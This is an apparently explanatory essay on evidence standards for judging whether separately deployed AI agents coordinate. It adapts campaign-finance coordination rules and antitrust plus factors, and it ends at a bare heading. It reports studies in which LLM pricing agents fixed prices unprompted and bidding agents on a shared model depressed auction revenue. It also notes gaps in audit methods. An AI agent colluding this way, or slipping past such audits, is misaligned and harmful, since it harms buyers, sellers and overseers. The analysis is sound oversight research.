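# How to decide whether separately deployed AI agents are coordinating: evidence standards from campaign-finance and antitrust law

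## The question and the terms needed to answer it

An AI agent is an AI system that makes decisions or takes actions for someone over many steps, such as bidding, buying or posting. Companies and individuals increasingly run such agents, and agents with different owners now operate in the same markets and on the same platforms. When these agents act alike, an auditor, who might work for a regulator or the platform, has to decide whether they are coordinating or whether each would have done the same thing alone.

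*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which it is hard to tell whether agents are coordinating. Two firms enter bidding agents in the same auctions. Both agents run on the same trained model, but each firm writes its own instructions. The agents never exchange messages, and each agent's bids, viewed alone, look like those of a competitive bidder. The seller still receives less than two independent bidders would have paid.

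The seller loses revenue when two firms' bids rise and fall together. Suppose the highest bidder wins and pays its bid, and each bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the bids are independent, the higher one averages 2/3, because a high bid from one firm often makes up for a low bid from the other. If the bids are always identical, the higher bid averages only 1/2. The seller loses a quarter of the revenue, even though each firm's bids, viewed alone, look the same as before. (Taking turns would make the bidders pay more, since the higher bid averages 3/4 if one firm bids high whenever the other bids low.) Xu and colleagues found a far weaker link than this perfect lockstep when they ran real language models in simulated auctions, but on average it did appear between agents on the same model and not between agents on different ones.

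### Four explanations for acting alike

The most familiar explanation is agreement. Operators, the people or firms that deploy the agents, can agree with each other and have software carry out the agreement. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026), a guidance post by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, describes two online poster sellers who agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used pricing software to keep to the agreement. Agents can also reach an agreement that no operator asked for. In simulations in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), pricing agents with a communication channel used it to coordinate, although their instructions did not tell them to. In one experiment, three agents settled into a leader-follower pattern that raised prices. In another, the agents agreed to fix prices from the outset.

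Information can also pass between rival firms through a third party. The firms may buy pricing advice from the same consultant or software vendor, which may pool what it learns from each of them. Each firm's prices then reflect its rivals' private plans, even though the firms never speak to one another. The CMA warns that such an exchange can keep prices high without an explicit agreement, and that a firm may break UK law by following a recommendation that draws on a rival's confidential data, whether or not anyone told the firm that the data was used.

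In the auction case, the explanation is a shared model. The supplier sells the same trained system to both firms without passing any client's secrets to anyone. Two copies of that system tend to respond to the same auction in similar ways, including ways that the auction's public details do not explain. Xu and colleagues point out that whoever supplies the model determines how closely the bids move together, so the profit could go to a third party rather than the bidders, while both firms bid in good faith.

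Finally, agents may act alike because they are reacting to the same public facts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, gives the example of shopping agents that look for the cheapest insurance or energy. When one seller trims its price, many agents switch to it at once. If that seller then raises its price to cope with the surge, they may all leave together. The effect on the market can be severe, even though each agent would have made the same move if it had been the only one there.

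These explanations can overlap. Two operators might use the same vendor and model while watching the same news, so an auditor who has found one cause has not ruled out the others.

Tacit collusion is hard to place on the list. The term refers to rivals keeping prices high by watching and anticipating one another, without an agreement. Like the shopping agents, they use only public information, but that information is about each other, and each seller sets its price based on how it expects its rivals to respond. Intent is little help in classifying such cases. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, consider it nearly impossible to prove whether a language-model agent meant to coordinate or arrived at a profitable pattern by accident.

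### Agents, operators and base models

An agent works in a loop, unlike a chatbot that answers a single question. Reid and colleagues describe a system that plans a step, acts, observes the result and repeats. A language model does the planning, and surrounding software turns its output into actions and feeds the results back to the model.

Some definitions are stricter. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents thirty widely used agents and includes only systems that pursue high-level goals with little supervision, can change things in their environment, and adapt to a range of tasks. A program that only bids in auctions would fail the last condition but could still coordinate with another bidder, so the broader definition is more useful to an auditor.

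The operator is the person or firm that deploys an agent and on whose behalf it acts. The operator is often not the party that built the agent. HubSpot, for example, sells a tool that businesses use to set up their own agents. The business, which is the operator, fills in templates and decides which events trigger the agent, while HubSpot supplies the platform and OpenAI supplies the models. Staufer and colleagues note that with such products, neither the platform provider nor the customer fully controls, or can see, what the other contributes. An operator could answer an auditor's questions in good faith and still be unable to explain why its agent chose a particular action.

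An agent's base model is the trained model it runs on. Most agents share a base model with other agents. At the end of 2025, almost all of the thirty agents in the index relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. The only developers in the index that run their own models are the companies behind those families and some Chinese developers.

"Separately deployed" refers only to who runs each agent. Two such agents may still share a base model or a vendor, and an operator usually cannot find out whether they do. Reid and colleagues note that a firm can neither influence nor see its counterparties' choice of model unless the rules of a shared marketplace force them to disclose it.

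Agents built on different base models are not necessarily independent either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by models from three developers and finds that their errors correlate at about 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Typical figures for human forecasters are 0.1 to 0.3. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) had four models from four companies set prices in a simulated market with no way to communicate. When all four sellers ran Claude, they captured 79 percent of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. With Gemini the figure was 72 percent, with DeepSeek 24 percent, and with GPT zero. Taken together, markets with a mix of models did not differ significantly in collusion from markets with only one, and adding Gemini tended to make a market more collusive.

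*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports contrary evidence from simulations. Giving agents access to different data cut the price rise from 22 percent to 7 percent, and pitting language models against an older kind of learning algorithm prevented sustained coordination. This may mean that differences in data and type of algorithm matter more than which company trained the model. Lee used only the cheapest model from each provider, with reasoning at its lowest setting, so stronger models may behave differently.

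### Definition, evidence and certainty

People arguing about whether agents are coordinating often fail to separate what counts as coordination, what evidence would show it, and how sure one has to be.

Coordination here means decisions fitted together through a link between agents or their operators, beyond each reacting separately to the same facts. An agreement is such a link, and so is a vendor who carries one client's plans to another. Reading the same weather forecast does not count as a link. A shared base model is harder to classify. It can make two agents' decisions move together more than public facts explain, so the decisions are not independent. Yet neither operator has done anything towards the other, and both may be unaware that they use the same model. Someone has to decide whether a rule should cover that situation, and bidding data can't settle the question.

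Coordination is also broader than collusion, which Idowu and colleagues describe as a coordinated departure from rules or norms that benefits the participants at others' expense. For example, two delivery agents that arrange not to block the same loading bay are coordinating, but no one has reason to object.

An auditor might look for messages between the agents, a common supplier, or bids that stay correlated after accounting for all public information. Each kind of evidence bears on a different explanation. The absence of messages is evidence against an explicit agreement, but it has almost no bearing on whether the agents share a model. In the auction case, an auditor can't detect coordination from one agent's price history, however long, because each agent's bids are normal on their own and the problem is how the two sets of bids line up.

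An auditor does not have to establish what went on inside the agent. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* compares agents to human executives. Nobody can verify whether executives kept prices high through strategic reasoning or through habits picked up on the job, and enforcement against tacit collusion targets "conduct, not cognition".

How sure the auditor must be depends on how the finding will be used. Suppose a platform hosts forty agents and tests all 780 pairs for suspicious similarity. If the test wrongly flags 5 percent of independent pairs (its false-positive rate), it will flag an average of 39 pairs even when every agent is independent. That error rate may be acceptable for choosing which operators to ask for more information, but it is far too high for choosing which to fine. The CMA likewise treats its own statistical screening as one part of a wider body of evidence, not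 as a substitute for legal and economic analysis.

People get confused when they treat an answer to one question as an answer to another. If they conclude that agents did not coordinate because the agents never communicated, they are treating the lack of one kind of evidence as a definition. They make the opposite mistake when they take almost identical bids as enough to establish collusion.

### Why independence matters

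Markets rely on rivals making decisions separately, because a seller who fears being undercut keeps prices down. Lee cites work on German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, who found that margins rose after both stations in a local duopoly adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Reid and colleagues put the rise at roughly 36 percent in markets with two or three sellers. The software did not use language models and had no explicit channel for communicating.

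In US federal elections, an outside group such as a super PAC can spend without limit on advertisements supporting a candidate if it acts independently of the campaign. If the two coordinate, the law generally treats the spending as a contribution to the candidate, which is strictly limited. A campaign and an outside group might each deploy an AI agent to buy advertising, and the group's agent might keep filling exactly the gaps in the campaign's schedule. Both agents may have studied the same public polls and advertising records, or a vendor that serves both clients may have revealed the campaign's plans to the group. The advertisements would look the same in either case, but only the vendor's disclosure would be a problem.

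The third example concerns AI systems that check one another's work. Developers often ask several models to judge an answer and take a majority vote, on the theory that independent judges will rarely make the same mistake. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families on questions of whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. The errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent votes as the number of judges divided by one plus the correlation times the number of other judges, which here is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could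 never raise this number above about 2.6.

The ten AI judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges, and changing the model family, prompt style or random training seed did not remove their shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a model acting as judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake, which inflates scores, especially for models from the same provider. These errors arose without any conspiracy, but a firm that relied on a unanimous panel would still have far less assurance than it thought.

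### Two legal models

US law has two well-developed ways of deciding whether parties who should act independently have done so. Campaign-finance law looks at dealings between a campaign and an outside spender. Under some of its tests, contact through a common vendor or a former employee can make spending "coordinated" if that person uses or passes on information that matters to the advertisement, even without any agreement. No rule or court has applied these tests to AI agents, so using them that way means reasoning by analogy.

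Antitrust law's main prohibition on collusion applies only where there is an agreement. Rivals do not violate it merely by charging the same price, and an accuser needs further facts that make an agreement more likely than independent action. This requirement protects firms that respond sensibly to the same market. It also means that the prohibition does not cover the two bidders in the auction case because, as Xu and colleagues observe, there is no agreement between them.

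## The campaign-finance test: contact and use of information, without proof of agreement

US law separates independent political spending from coordinated spending because of *Buckley v. Valeo*, a 1976 Supreme Court decision. Congress had capped both gifts to candidates and independent spending to influence elections. Judge Joyce Hens Green (1999) explains in *Federal Election Com'n v. Christian Coalition* that the Court upheld the caps on gifts because a large gift can buy a political favour and a cap on giving restricts the donor's speech only a little. The Court struck down the caps on independent spending because they restricted people's own political speech directly and did much less to prevent corruption.

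That left an obvious way around the contribution limits. An individual may now give a federal candidate $3,500 per election, but the limit would mean little if a donor who had reached it could pay the candidate's advertising bills instead. Justice Elena Kagan makes this point in her dissent in the Supreme Court's *National Republican Senatorial Committee et al. v. Federal Election Commission et al* (2026). She recalls that in *Buckley* the Court let Congress count coordinated spending as a contribution, since such payments amount to "disguised contributions". The legality of a million-dollar advertisement can therefore depend on what its funders heard from the campaign.

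### From negotiation to passing on information

*Buckley* did not settle how much contact makes spending coordinated. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces these laws, sued the Christian Coalition, a conservative religious group that distributed millions of voter guides in the early 1990s. The FEC argued that the group's talks with campaign staff had turned the guides into illegal contributions. Judge Green ruled in 1999 that if a campaign had neither asked for the guides nor controlled them, the FEC had to show "substantial discussion or negotiation" over such things as their contents, timing or audience. It also had to show that those talks had made the group and the campaign partners or joint venturers.

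Few of the FEC's allegations met this standard. According to the FEC's summary of the case, the group's executive director, Ralph Reed, talked extensively with President Bush's 1992 campaign about its strategy, and the group told the campaign that it planned to issue guides. Green found no coordination, mainly because the campaign's staff knew of the plans and chose not to discuss them. In three congressional races, someone was active in both the group and the campaign at the same time, but inside knowledge did not count as coordination without some more overt act. Only Oliver North's 1994 Senate campaign remained in dispute, because his campaign manager might have discussed with Reed which issues the guide should cover.

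The FEC wrote Green's standard into its regulations in December 2000. Congress repealed that rule in the Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002 and told the agency to write another. The Act, as quoted in a Department of Justice brief, specified that the new regulations "shall not require agreement or formal collaboration to establish coordination".

In *McConnell v. FEC* (2003), the Supreme Court rejected the argument by opponents of the 2002 act that a coordination rule was too broad and too vague if it did not require an agreement. The law had never required an agreement for spending coordinated with candidates, and Congress had always treated spending that followed a wink or a nod as coordinated.

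### The three parts of the rule

The replacement took effect in February 2003. Its current text is section 109.21 of title 11 of the federal regulations, *What is a “coordinated communication”?* (eCFR). An advertisement or other communication counts as coordinated only if it meets all three of the section's tests.

A communication meets the payment test if someone other than the campaign or party in question pays for at least part of it. The content test concerns what the communication contains and when and where it runs. The conduct test concerns dealings between the payer and the campaign. Any one of several kinds of conduct is enough, including a request or suggestion, material involvement in decisions, and substantial discussion. Two further standards cover private information that arrives through a shared vendor or a former employee. When a communication meets all three tests, the payment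 counts as a contribution to the candidate.

Paragraph (e) of the regulation repeats that coordination requires neither agreement nor formal collaboration, and defines both. An agreement is a "mutual understanding or meeting of the minds" on any material aspect of the communication or its distribution. Formal collaboration is "planned, or systematically organized, work" on it. These definitions are broad, since an understanding about timing alone would be an agreement. An investigator who can prove neither may still be able to prove coordination.

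If a campaign and a super PAC each used an AI agent to buy advertising, the regulation would still cover the super PAC's spending, but no regulator or court has decided whether a message from the campaign's agent counts as a message from the campaign. The regulation does not apply outside elections, where an auditor can use it only as a model.

Using it that way requires two adjustments. The payment test becomes a check that the agents have different operators, because a firm that runs both is only coordinating with itself. The auditor also has to apply the conduct standards in both directions. In an election, the campaign has the plans and the outside group does the spending, but either of two bidding agents could ask the other for a favour.

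### Request or suggestion

A communication meets this standard if an outside group creates, produces or distributes it at the campaign's request or suggestion, even if the group never replied to the campaign. Suppose a campaign manager tells the director of a super PAC that the campaign could use some help in Ohio next week, and the director says nothing. If the super PAC runs advertisements there because of that remark, the spending meets the standard.

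If the idea comes from the group instead, the standard is met only if the campaign assents, which makes this version much closer to an ordinary agreement. A campaign that hears of a group's plans and ignores them, as Bush's staff did in 1992, has not assented.

By analogy, an auditor of AI agents would look for a request from one agent or operator that another agent then carries out. Suppose one bidding agent writes to another, "Please leave lot 12 to us." The second agent has bid on every similar lot, but it stays out of this one and never answers. The message and the change in behaviour are good evidence that the request worked. If the second agent had already withdrawn when the message arrived, the request could not have caused the withdrawal, so the auditor needs accurate times for both events.

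A request between agents might also be a note in a shared file or a comment attached to an order. Software often acknowledges every message automatically, so the auditor has to be careful not to treat an automatic receipt as acceptance when it shows only that the proposal arrived.

### Material involvement

Under the regulation, a campaign must not be materially involved in any of these decisions about a communication that someone else is paying for: its content, intended audience, means of delivery, particular media outlet, timing or frequency, or the size of a printed piece or length of a broadcast. A campaign that reviews a group's advertising schedule and has two spots moved to a different week has been involved in timing, even if it never saw the advertisements.

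Green's 1999 test would have required the campaign to control the communication or negotiate over it. Under the current standard, a communication can be coordinated even if the group keeps the final say. The standard does not apply if the material information came from a public source. This exception also covers substantial discussion, but not requests.

For AI agents, the analogous decisions would be what an agent offers, to whom, on which platform, when, and at what price or in what quantity. Much of the evidence would be in access records rather than conversations. An auditor would check whether one operator, or its agent, could edit or approve the other agent's plans, or had written some of its instructions. Access alone should not be enough, since firms share documents for many good reasons. An edit or approval that changed what the other agent did would be stronger evidence. For instance,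 two sellers' agents might use a shared calendar to arrange deliveries. If one agent moves the other's planned discount to a later week and the other follows the new date, the first has taken part in a pricing decision.

### Substantial discussion

This standard applies when a group produces or distributes a communication after a substantial discussion about it with the campaign. A discussion is substantial if it gives the payer information about the campaign's "plans, projects, activities, or needs" that is material to the communication. The regulation does not define "material". A workable reading is that the information changed what the group produced or decided.

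Whether a discussion is substantial therefore doesn't depend on its length. A one-minute call about an upcoming advertisement is substantial if the group learns that the campaign will stop advertising in Ohio on Friday and buys time there for Saturday. An hour of general talk about the election may not be.

Information only has to pass from the campaign to the payer, not back. This is where the rule departs furthest from the 1999 decision, in which Green held that coordination "requires some to-and-fro". Reed's talks with the Bush campaign might be judged differently today if they touched on the voter guides and what he learned affected the guides.

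By analogy, an auditor would need to show that one agent received information about another operator's private plans and that the information changed a decision. The number of messages is a poor guide. Two delivery agents may exchange thousands of messages about a loading bay without affecting any price, while a single message containing a firm's maximum bid for an auction could change a rival's bid. Such a message is usually easy to find if the platform keeps logs, but it is harder to show that it changed the bid, because the agent that received it might have chosen the same bid anyway.

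The bidding agents that Xu and colleagues studied would meet none of these three standards, because they had no contact and took no part in each other's decisions. Standards based on direct contact can't detect a link that is only a shared base model.

### Whose messages count

Campaigns mostly act through staff and consultants, so the FEC also had to decide whose words count as the campaign's. In campaign-finance law, an "agent" is a person who acts for a campaign or party. The FEC proposed to limit the term to people with "actual authority, either express or implied", to take actions such as requesting an advertisement.

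The FEC (2003) describes the argument that followed. Seven commenters thought the proposal too broad, partly because a campaign might have to answer for someone who was acting for a different client at the time. Eight others, including the main sponsors of the 2002 act, thought it too narrow. A junior employee could sit in on a strategy meeting and then, without authorisation, tell an outside group what was said. The sponsors wanted the analysis to depend on whether the information was conveyed, not on who conveyed it. Another commenter warned that the FEC's approach would encourage campaigns to share plans with staff and make no effort to control what they passed on. The FEC kept actual authority as its test.

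The sponsors' position is easier to apply to AI agents. An operator might tell an agent to get the best price without specifying what it may reveal to do so. An auditor would struggle to say whether the operator had authorised a particular disclosure, but could see from the logs that the agent had made it. A test based on authority would also reward operators for keeping their instructions vague. But an operator whose agent was tricked into revealing its plans has done little wrong, so the auditor might treat the disclosure as proof of a link and consider blame later.

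### Limiting the test to decisions that matter

The content test keeps most political activity out of the rule. A communication meets it in any of five ways:

- It is an "electioneering communication", which is a broadcast, cable or satellite advertisement that names a candidate shortly before an election.
- It republishes the campaign's own material.
- It expressly calls for a candidate's election or defeat.
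- It refers to a candidate or party, in the relevant area, close to an election. For House and Senate candidates this means the last 90 days before a primary or general election. For presidential candidates the period starts 120 days before an area's primary and runs through the general election.
- It has no reasonable interpretation except as an appeal to vote for or against a candidate.

Suppose a group runs a newspaper advertisement a year before any election, asking readers to call their senator about a farm bill. The advertisement doesn't mention voting or reuse campaign material. Even if the senator's campaign suggested the advertisement and picked the date, it would not be a coordinated communication under this regulation.

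An auditor of AI agents would need a similar limit, because agents often coordinate for harmless reasons. A platform could list the decisions that operators must make separately, such as bids and prices, and leave out delivery times and technical formats. It could also apply the list only for a set period, such as from the announcement of an auction until it closes.

This would also reduce false alarms. If only ten of the forty agents in the earlier example make decisions on the list, the auditor has 45 pairs to test instead of 780, and the average number of false alarms falls from 39 to about two. But operators will know the limits, so two bidders could settle their plans the day before the announcement, just as a campaign and a group can discuss an advertisement that will run on the ninety-first day.

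### A version for AI-assisted political posting

*Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) proposes borrowing the FEC's rule for a different kind of AI system, one used for what the paper calls "cyborg propaganda". An organiser uses an app to send thousands of supporters an instruction, such as to oppose a tax bill. The app's AI writes a different post for each supporter in that person's own style, and the supporters publish the posts from their real accounts, so readers see what looks like a spontaneous wave of opinion. The paper cites reporting on one such product, LogiVote, with confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal.

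Kunst and colleagues would make the companies behind these apps register as political action committees or something equivalent, which would force them to disclose their funding. They consider the FEC's test "not directly transposable" because it governs dealings between two identifiable parties, and here a platform stands between an organiser and a crowd. In their adaptation, a platform would have to register if it met three conditions, whether its users are volunteers or paid. The platform writes, substantially drafts or algorithmically selects what users post. It ties users' behaviour to a central directive that determines content and timing. A political actor pays it for this service.

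The adaptation keeps the FEC's requirement that several conditions all be met, and it does not require agreement among the users. It examines how the product works, which an election authority can inspect directly, rather than whether private information changed a decision. Because one condition is payment from a political actor, a party that built such an app for itself, or an enthusiast who ran one for free, might not have to register. Kunst and colleagues acknowledge that platforms offering both neutral scheduling tools and AI-written templates would need further guidance. The proposal is conceptual, so it is unclear how many ordinary campaigning apps it would catch.

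The condition about a central directive is the most useful part for separately deployed agents. If many operators' agents take their content and timing from one hub, an auditor who finds the hub's directive does not have to prove contact between each pair of agents. The condition would not help with two bidding agents on the same base model, because the model's supplier gives them no instruction about any particular auction.

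### The 2026 ruling on party spending

Congress had also limited what political parties could spend in coordination with their own candidates. In 2026 the limit for a national party committee ranged from $65,300 to $130,600 for a House candidate and from $130,600 to $4,071,800 for a Senate candidate, depending on the state. On June 30, 2026, in *NRSC v. FEC*, the Supreme Court struck down these limits by six votes to three.

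Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority. The government may restrict campaign money only to prevent the exchange of political favours for money, or the appearance of it. The majority thought other rules already did enough to stop donors from using parties to get around the limits on gifts to candidates. Those limits remain in force, parties must disclose their donors and spending, and a gift that a donor directs through a party to a particular candidate counts as a gift to that candidate. Kavanaugh added that most states let parties coordinate freely with candidates for state office and that no evidence of corruption had emerged there. The decision overruled *Colorado II*, which upheld the limits on coordinated party spending in 2001.

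Kagan's dissent, which Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined, describes how a donor's money can reach a candidate through the parties. A donor can write a single cheque for $551,300 to a joint fundraising committee, with $7,000 going to the candidate, $44,300 to the national party and $10,000 to each of fifty state parties. The state parties usually pass their shares to the national party, often within a day or two. Without the limits, the national party can spend the money on the candidate's bills, from advertising to rent. The rule on directed gifts doesn't apply because the donor never has to say which candidate the money is for. Kagan concludes that a donor can now get about 80 times the individual limit to a candidate.

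The majority said in a footnote that its decision does not address the limits on coordinated spending by outside groups. It cited the government's argument that parties have an especially strong interest in working with their candidates. A super PAC that coordinates with a campaign is therefore still making a contribution. Kagan noted that the majority had not changed this rule but suggested that observers of the Court's recent decisions "might reasonably beware". The conduct standards also remain in place and were still in the eCFR in August 2026.

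The justices disagreed about whether the party limits were needed to prevent corruption, not about how to prove coordination, since parties and their candidates work together openly. A platform that borrowed the conduct standards would likewise need a separate reason to forbid any coordination it found by using them.

### Vagueness and lawful contact

Critics have long objected that coordination rules are too vague. Advocacy groups routinely talk to elected officials, many of whom are also candidates. If such a conversation might turn a later advertisement into an illegal contribution, a cautious group will avoid either the conversation or the advertisement. First-time candidates without experienced lawyers are especially likely to break a rule they don't understand. A 2001 statement on former commissioner Smith's FEC page says the agency's earlier practice gave groups "inadequate guidance"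 about what counted as coordinated, and calls the December 2000 rule an improvement. Congress repealed that rule a year later.

The current regulation has not removed the problem. When the FEC proposed it, several commenters asked what "material involvement" meant. One worried that a consultant with several clients might be guilty of coordination merely for "sharing information within his or her own head".

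In *McConnell*, the Supreme Court held that the lack of an agreement requirement did not make the law unconstitutionally vague. The regulation protects some ordinary contact. According to the FEC's plain-language guide, *Coordinated communications*, a candidate can answer a group's policy questions without meeting any of the conduct standards, as long as the answer does not include campaign plans. Even a long discussion of those plans counts only if the information was material to the communication.

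A stricter standard of proof has its own drawback. Commissioner Thomas of the FEC criticised Green's partnership test as too narrow, because *Buckley* had protected spending that was "totally independent" of the campaign. The Bush campaign's dealings with the Christian Coalition support his criticism. The group's director had discussed strategy at length with the campaign's staff, so it is hard to call the group totally independent.

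The reply is convincing for substantial discussion, where contact is harmless unless it conveys useful private information. It is weaker for suggestions, because a suggestion need not contain private information and a campaign worker may not realise that a casual remark counts as a suggestion.

AI agents would face a similar problem if auditors treated every message between them as suspicious. Agents that buy and sell have to exchange quotes, delivery dates and payment details, and operators might block useful messages to avoid suspicion. A platform could adapt the protection for policy questions by publishing a list of message types that do not count as evidence of coordination, such as order confirmations and answers about published terms. A platform can enforce such a list more easily than the FEC can supervise conversations, because it can require fixed message formats and keep a copy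 of every message. It would still have to check the contents, since an agent could put its next bid in the delivery notes.

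## The antitrust test: parallel conduct needs evidence of agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890), the main US law against collusion, prohibits any "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Courts read all of these words as requiring an agreement. In antitrust law, unlike in campaign finance, contact and the use of private information are only evidence of an agreement.

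### What counts as an agreement

The agreement need not be written or even spoken. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment* (2026), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived a lawsuit against casino-hotels using the same pricing software. The decision lists several accepted descriptions of an agreement, including a "unity of purpose", a "meeting of minds" and a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Under any of these, each party has to know of the plan and choose to take part.

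An agreement is illegal only if it restrains trade unreasonably. But courts treat agreements between rivals to fix prices or divide markets as unreasonable without examining their effects, so the main dispute in a price-fixing case is usually whether the rivals agreed.

This leaves some harmful pricing untouched. Chassang and Ortner (2022), in *Regulating Collusion*, quote Judge Richard Posner's remark that Section 1 "does not require sellers to compete" and only forbids them to agree not to. One reason for caution is the severity of the penalties, which few people would want to impose on a shopkeeper who only checked a competitor's price before changing their own. A person who fixes prices can go to prison for up to ten years, a company faces fines of $100 million or more, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

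### Inferring an agreement from circumstances

Conspirators rarely sign a contract, so most cases depend on circumstantial evidence. The classic example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). Interstate ran the leading cinemas in several Texas cities. Its manager wrote to eight film distributors and demanded that they impose restrictions, including a minimum ticket price, on the cheaper cinemas that showed films later. Each copy of the letter named all eight as addressees, so every distributor knew its rivals had received the same demand. The distributors then imposed restrictions.

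No one proved that the distributors had discussed the letter with each other. The Court held that joining the scheme "knowing that concerted action was contemplated and invited" was enough. A distributor that imposed the restrictions alone risked losing business to the others, so the plan made sense for each only if the rest took part.

The same reasoning could apply to AI agents, although no court has applied it to them. Suppose one seller's agent sends a proposed minimum price to every other seller's agent, each can see the full list of recipients, and all of them adopt the price within an hour. An auditor could infer an agreement without finding any replies. The visible list would matter a great deal, because an agent could not have been joining a common plan if the proposal appeared to have been sent to it alone.

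In *American Tobacco* (1946), the Court upheld the convictions of the three largest cigarette makers without evidence of an express agreement. Chassang and Ortner note that the companies charged essentially identical prices from 1928 to 1940. The companies even raised prices together during the Depression, when tobacco leaf was cheap.

After these two decisions, the Court held in *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954) that parallel conduct is not enough on its own to establish a violation. A cinema in suburban Baltimore had asked film distributors for new releases, and each had refused, keeping them for downtown theatres. The cinema argued that this parallel behaviour established a violation as a matter of law. As Wisehart explained in *Regulation of Business* (1954), the Court instead treated the existence of a conspiracy as a question of fact for the jury, which had sided with the distributors.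 The distributors had a good independent reason to refuse, since the suburban cinema's potential audience was less than a tenth of a downtown theatre's.

Later decisions set out how strong the evidence must be. In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), Monsanto, a herbicide maker, had cut off Spray-Rite, a discount distributor, after other distributors complained about its prices. The Court held that complaints followed by a termination did not prove a conspiracy, because manufacturers hear complaints all the time and may have their own reasons to act. The plaintiff needed evidence tending to exclude the possibility that the companies had acted independently. Spray-Rite won because it had such evidence, including evidence that Monsanto had pressed another discounter to charge its suggested prices and that the discounter had promised to do so.

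*Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986) applied this requirement to summary judgment, when a judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial. American television makers accused Japanese rivals of conspiring for some twenty years to sell at a loss and drive them out of business. The Court thought such a plan made little economic sense because the rivals would be taking certain losses in the hope of an uncertain monopoly. It required stronger evidence for a less plausible theory, partly because a mistaken verdict would punish firms for cutting prices.

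A plaintiff does not have to rule out every innocent explanation, but evidence that fits independent action as well as it fits agreement is not enough. Suppose two bidding agents raise their bids after a public report of a shortage. Each would probably have done so alone, so the increase does not help show an agreement. If both raise their bids by the same unusual amount two minutes after exchanging messages, independent action is a much less likely explanation.

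In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Court held that a complaint, the document that opens a case, must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and that parallel conduct alone is not enough. Customers had accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories, mainly because none had entered. The Court wanted to spare companies the expense of discovery, in which they have to hand over internal documents, when there was little to support the accusation.

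The best evidence of an agreement is often in documents that plaintiffs get through discovery. Chassang and Ortner describe how plaintiffs used to bring a case on suggestive public data and then find proof in discovery, but *Twombly* made this harder. A complaint that two firms' prices moved together and that their AI agents used the same model would probably fail. A platform that already holds its agents' message logs is in a better position because it can look for evidence of an agreement before accusing anyone.

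### Plus factors for AI agents

An accuser needs facts beyond parallel conduct, which lawyers call "plus factors". The Third Circuit names three broad kinds: a motive to conspire, conduct against the firm's own interests, and evidence of a traditional conspiracy, such as an exchange of assurances. The court does not treat this list as complete.

Motive is nearly useless as evidence of agreement between commercial agents, because almost every operator tells its pricing agent to make money, whether or not anyone has conspired. An instruction to protect the whole industry's profits, or to avoid taking customers from a named rival, would be more revealing.

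Conduct against self-interest seems to be more promising evidence of agreement. A seller with spare stock that refuses to undercut a high-priced rival appears to be giving up easy sales, and a secret deal might explain why. But the Third Circuit acknowledges that in a market with only a few sellers, evidence of motive and of conduct against self-interest often "largely restate" the fact that each firm watches the others.

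The simulated market in Lee's pricing experiments shows how high prices can persist without an agreement. Each of four sellers earns 0.08 per round when all charge the competitive price of 1.33, and 0.20 when all charge the monopoly price of 2.05. If one seller cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05, it earns 0.34 in that round. If all four then fall back to the competitive price, it earns 0.08 in each later round. Over three rounds, the seller earns 0.50 if it cuts its price and 0.60 if it doesn't. A seller that expects retaliation therefore has a selfish reason not to cut.

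The argument from self-interest also assumes that a firm can tell which prices serve its interests. Lee's agents often seemed unable to. In four of the twenty markets where every seller ran Gemini, prices stayed at 3.00, where all the agents had opened. This was so far above the monopoly price that each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned by competing. In fourteen of the twenty all-GPT markets, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2. If human executives kept forgoing profit like this, an investigator might reasonably suspect a deal, but with AI agents a bad pricing habit is at least as likely.

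Evidence of a traditional conspiracy remains persuasive because it does not depend on guessing what a rational seller would do. For AI agents, it might be an email between their operators, or a message in which one agent offers to hold its price if another does the same, and both then hold their prices.

An agent's private notes can mislead an auditor looking for evidence of agreement. Lee's agents could not communicate, but each kept short private notes on its plans and what it had learned. The words "collude" or "collusion" appeared in 21 percent of Claude's entries, 23 percent of Gemini's and 34 percent of DeepSeek's. They appeared in only 0.1 percent of GPT's, although GPT's prices were often the furthest above the competitive level. An auditor who searched the notes for incriminating words would have suspected agents that had never exchanged a message and overlooked GPT's.

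Exchanges of private information are stronger evidence of agreement. The Third Circuit explains that they are not automatically illegal but can support an inference of price-fixing. It also says that a firm that gives a rival confidential prices may be acting against its own interest in a way that mutual watching does not explain. An agent that sends a rival next week's prices once may have malfunctioned, but if the two agents send each other their upcoming prices every week and both keep prices high, an agreement is a much better explanation.

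Courts also consider sudden changes in business practice and opportunities to conspire. If several agents stop undercutting each other on the same day, an auditor should first check whether their supplier updated the model that day. Opportunity is weak evidence because agents on the same platform can nearly always contact one another.

It is also unsettled whether two operators have made an agreement if their agents exchange promises about prices without either operator knowing. Lee notes that scholars still disagree about who should be liable when no human intended to collude.

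### Whether the law should reach tacit collusion

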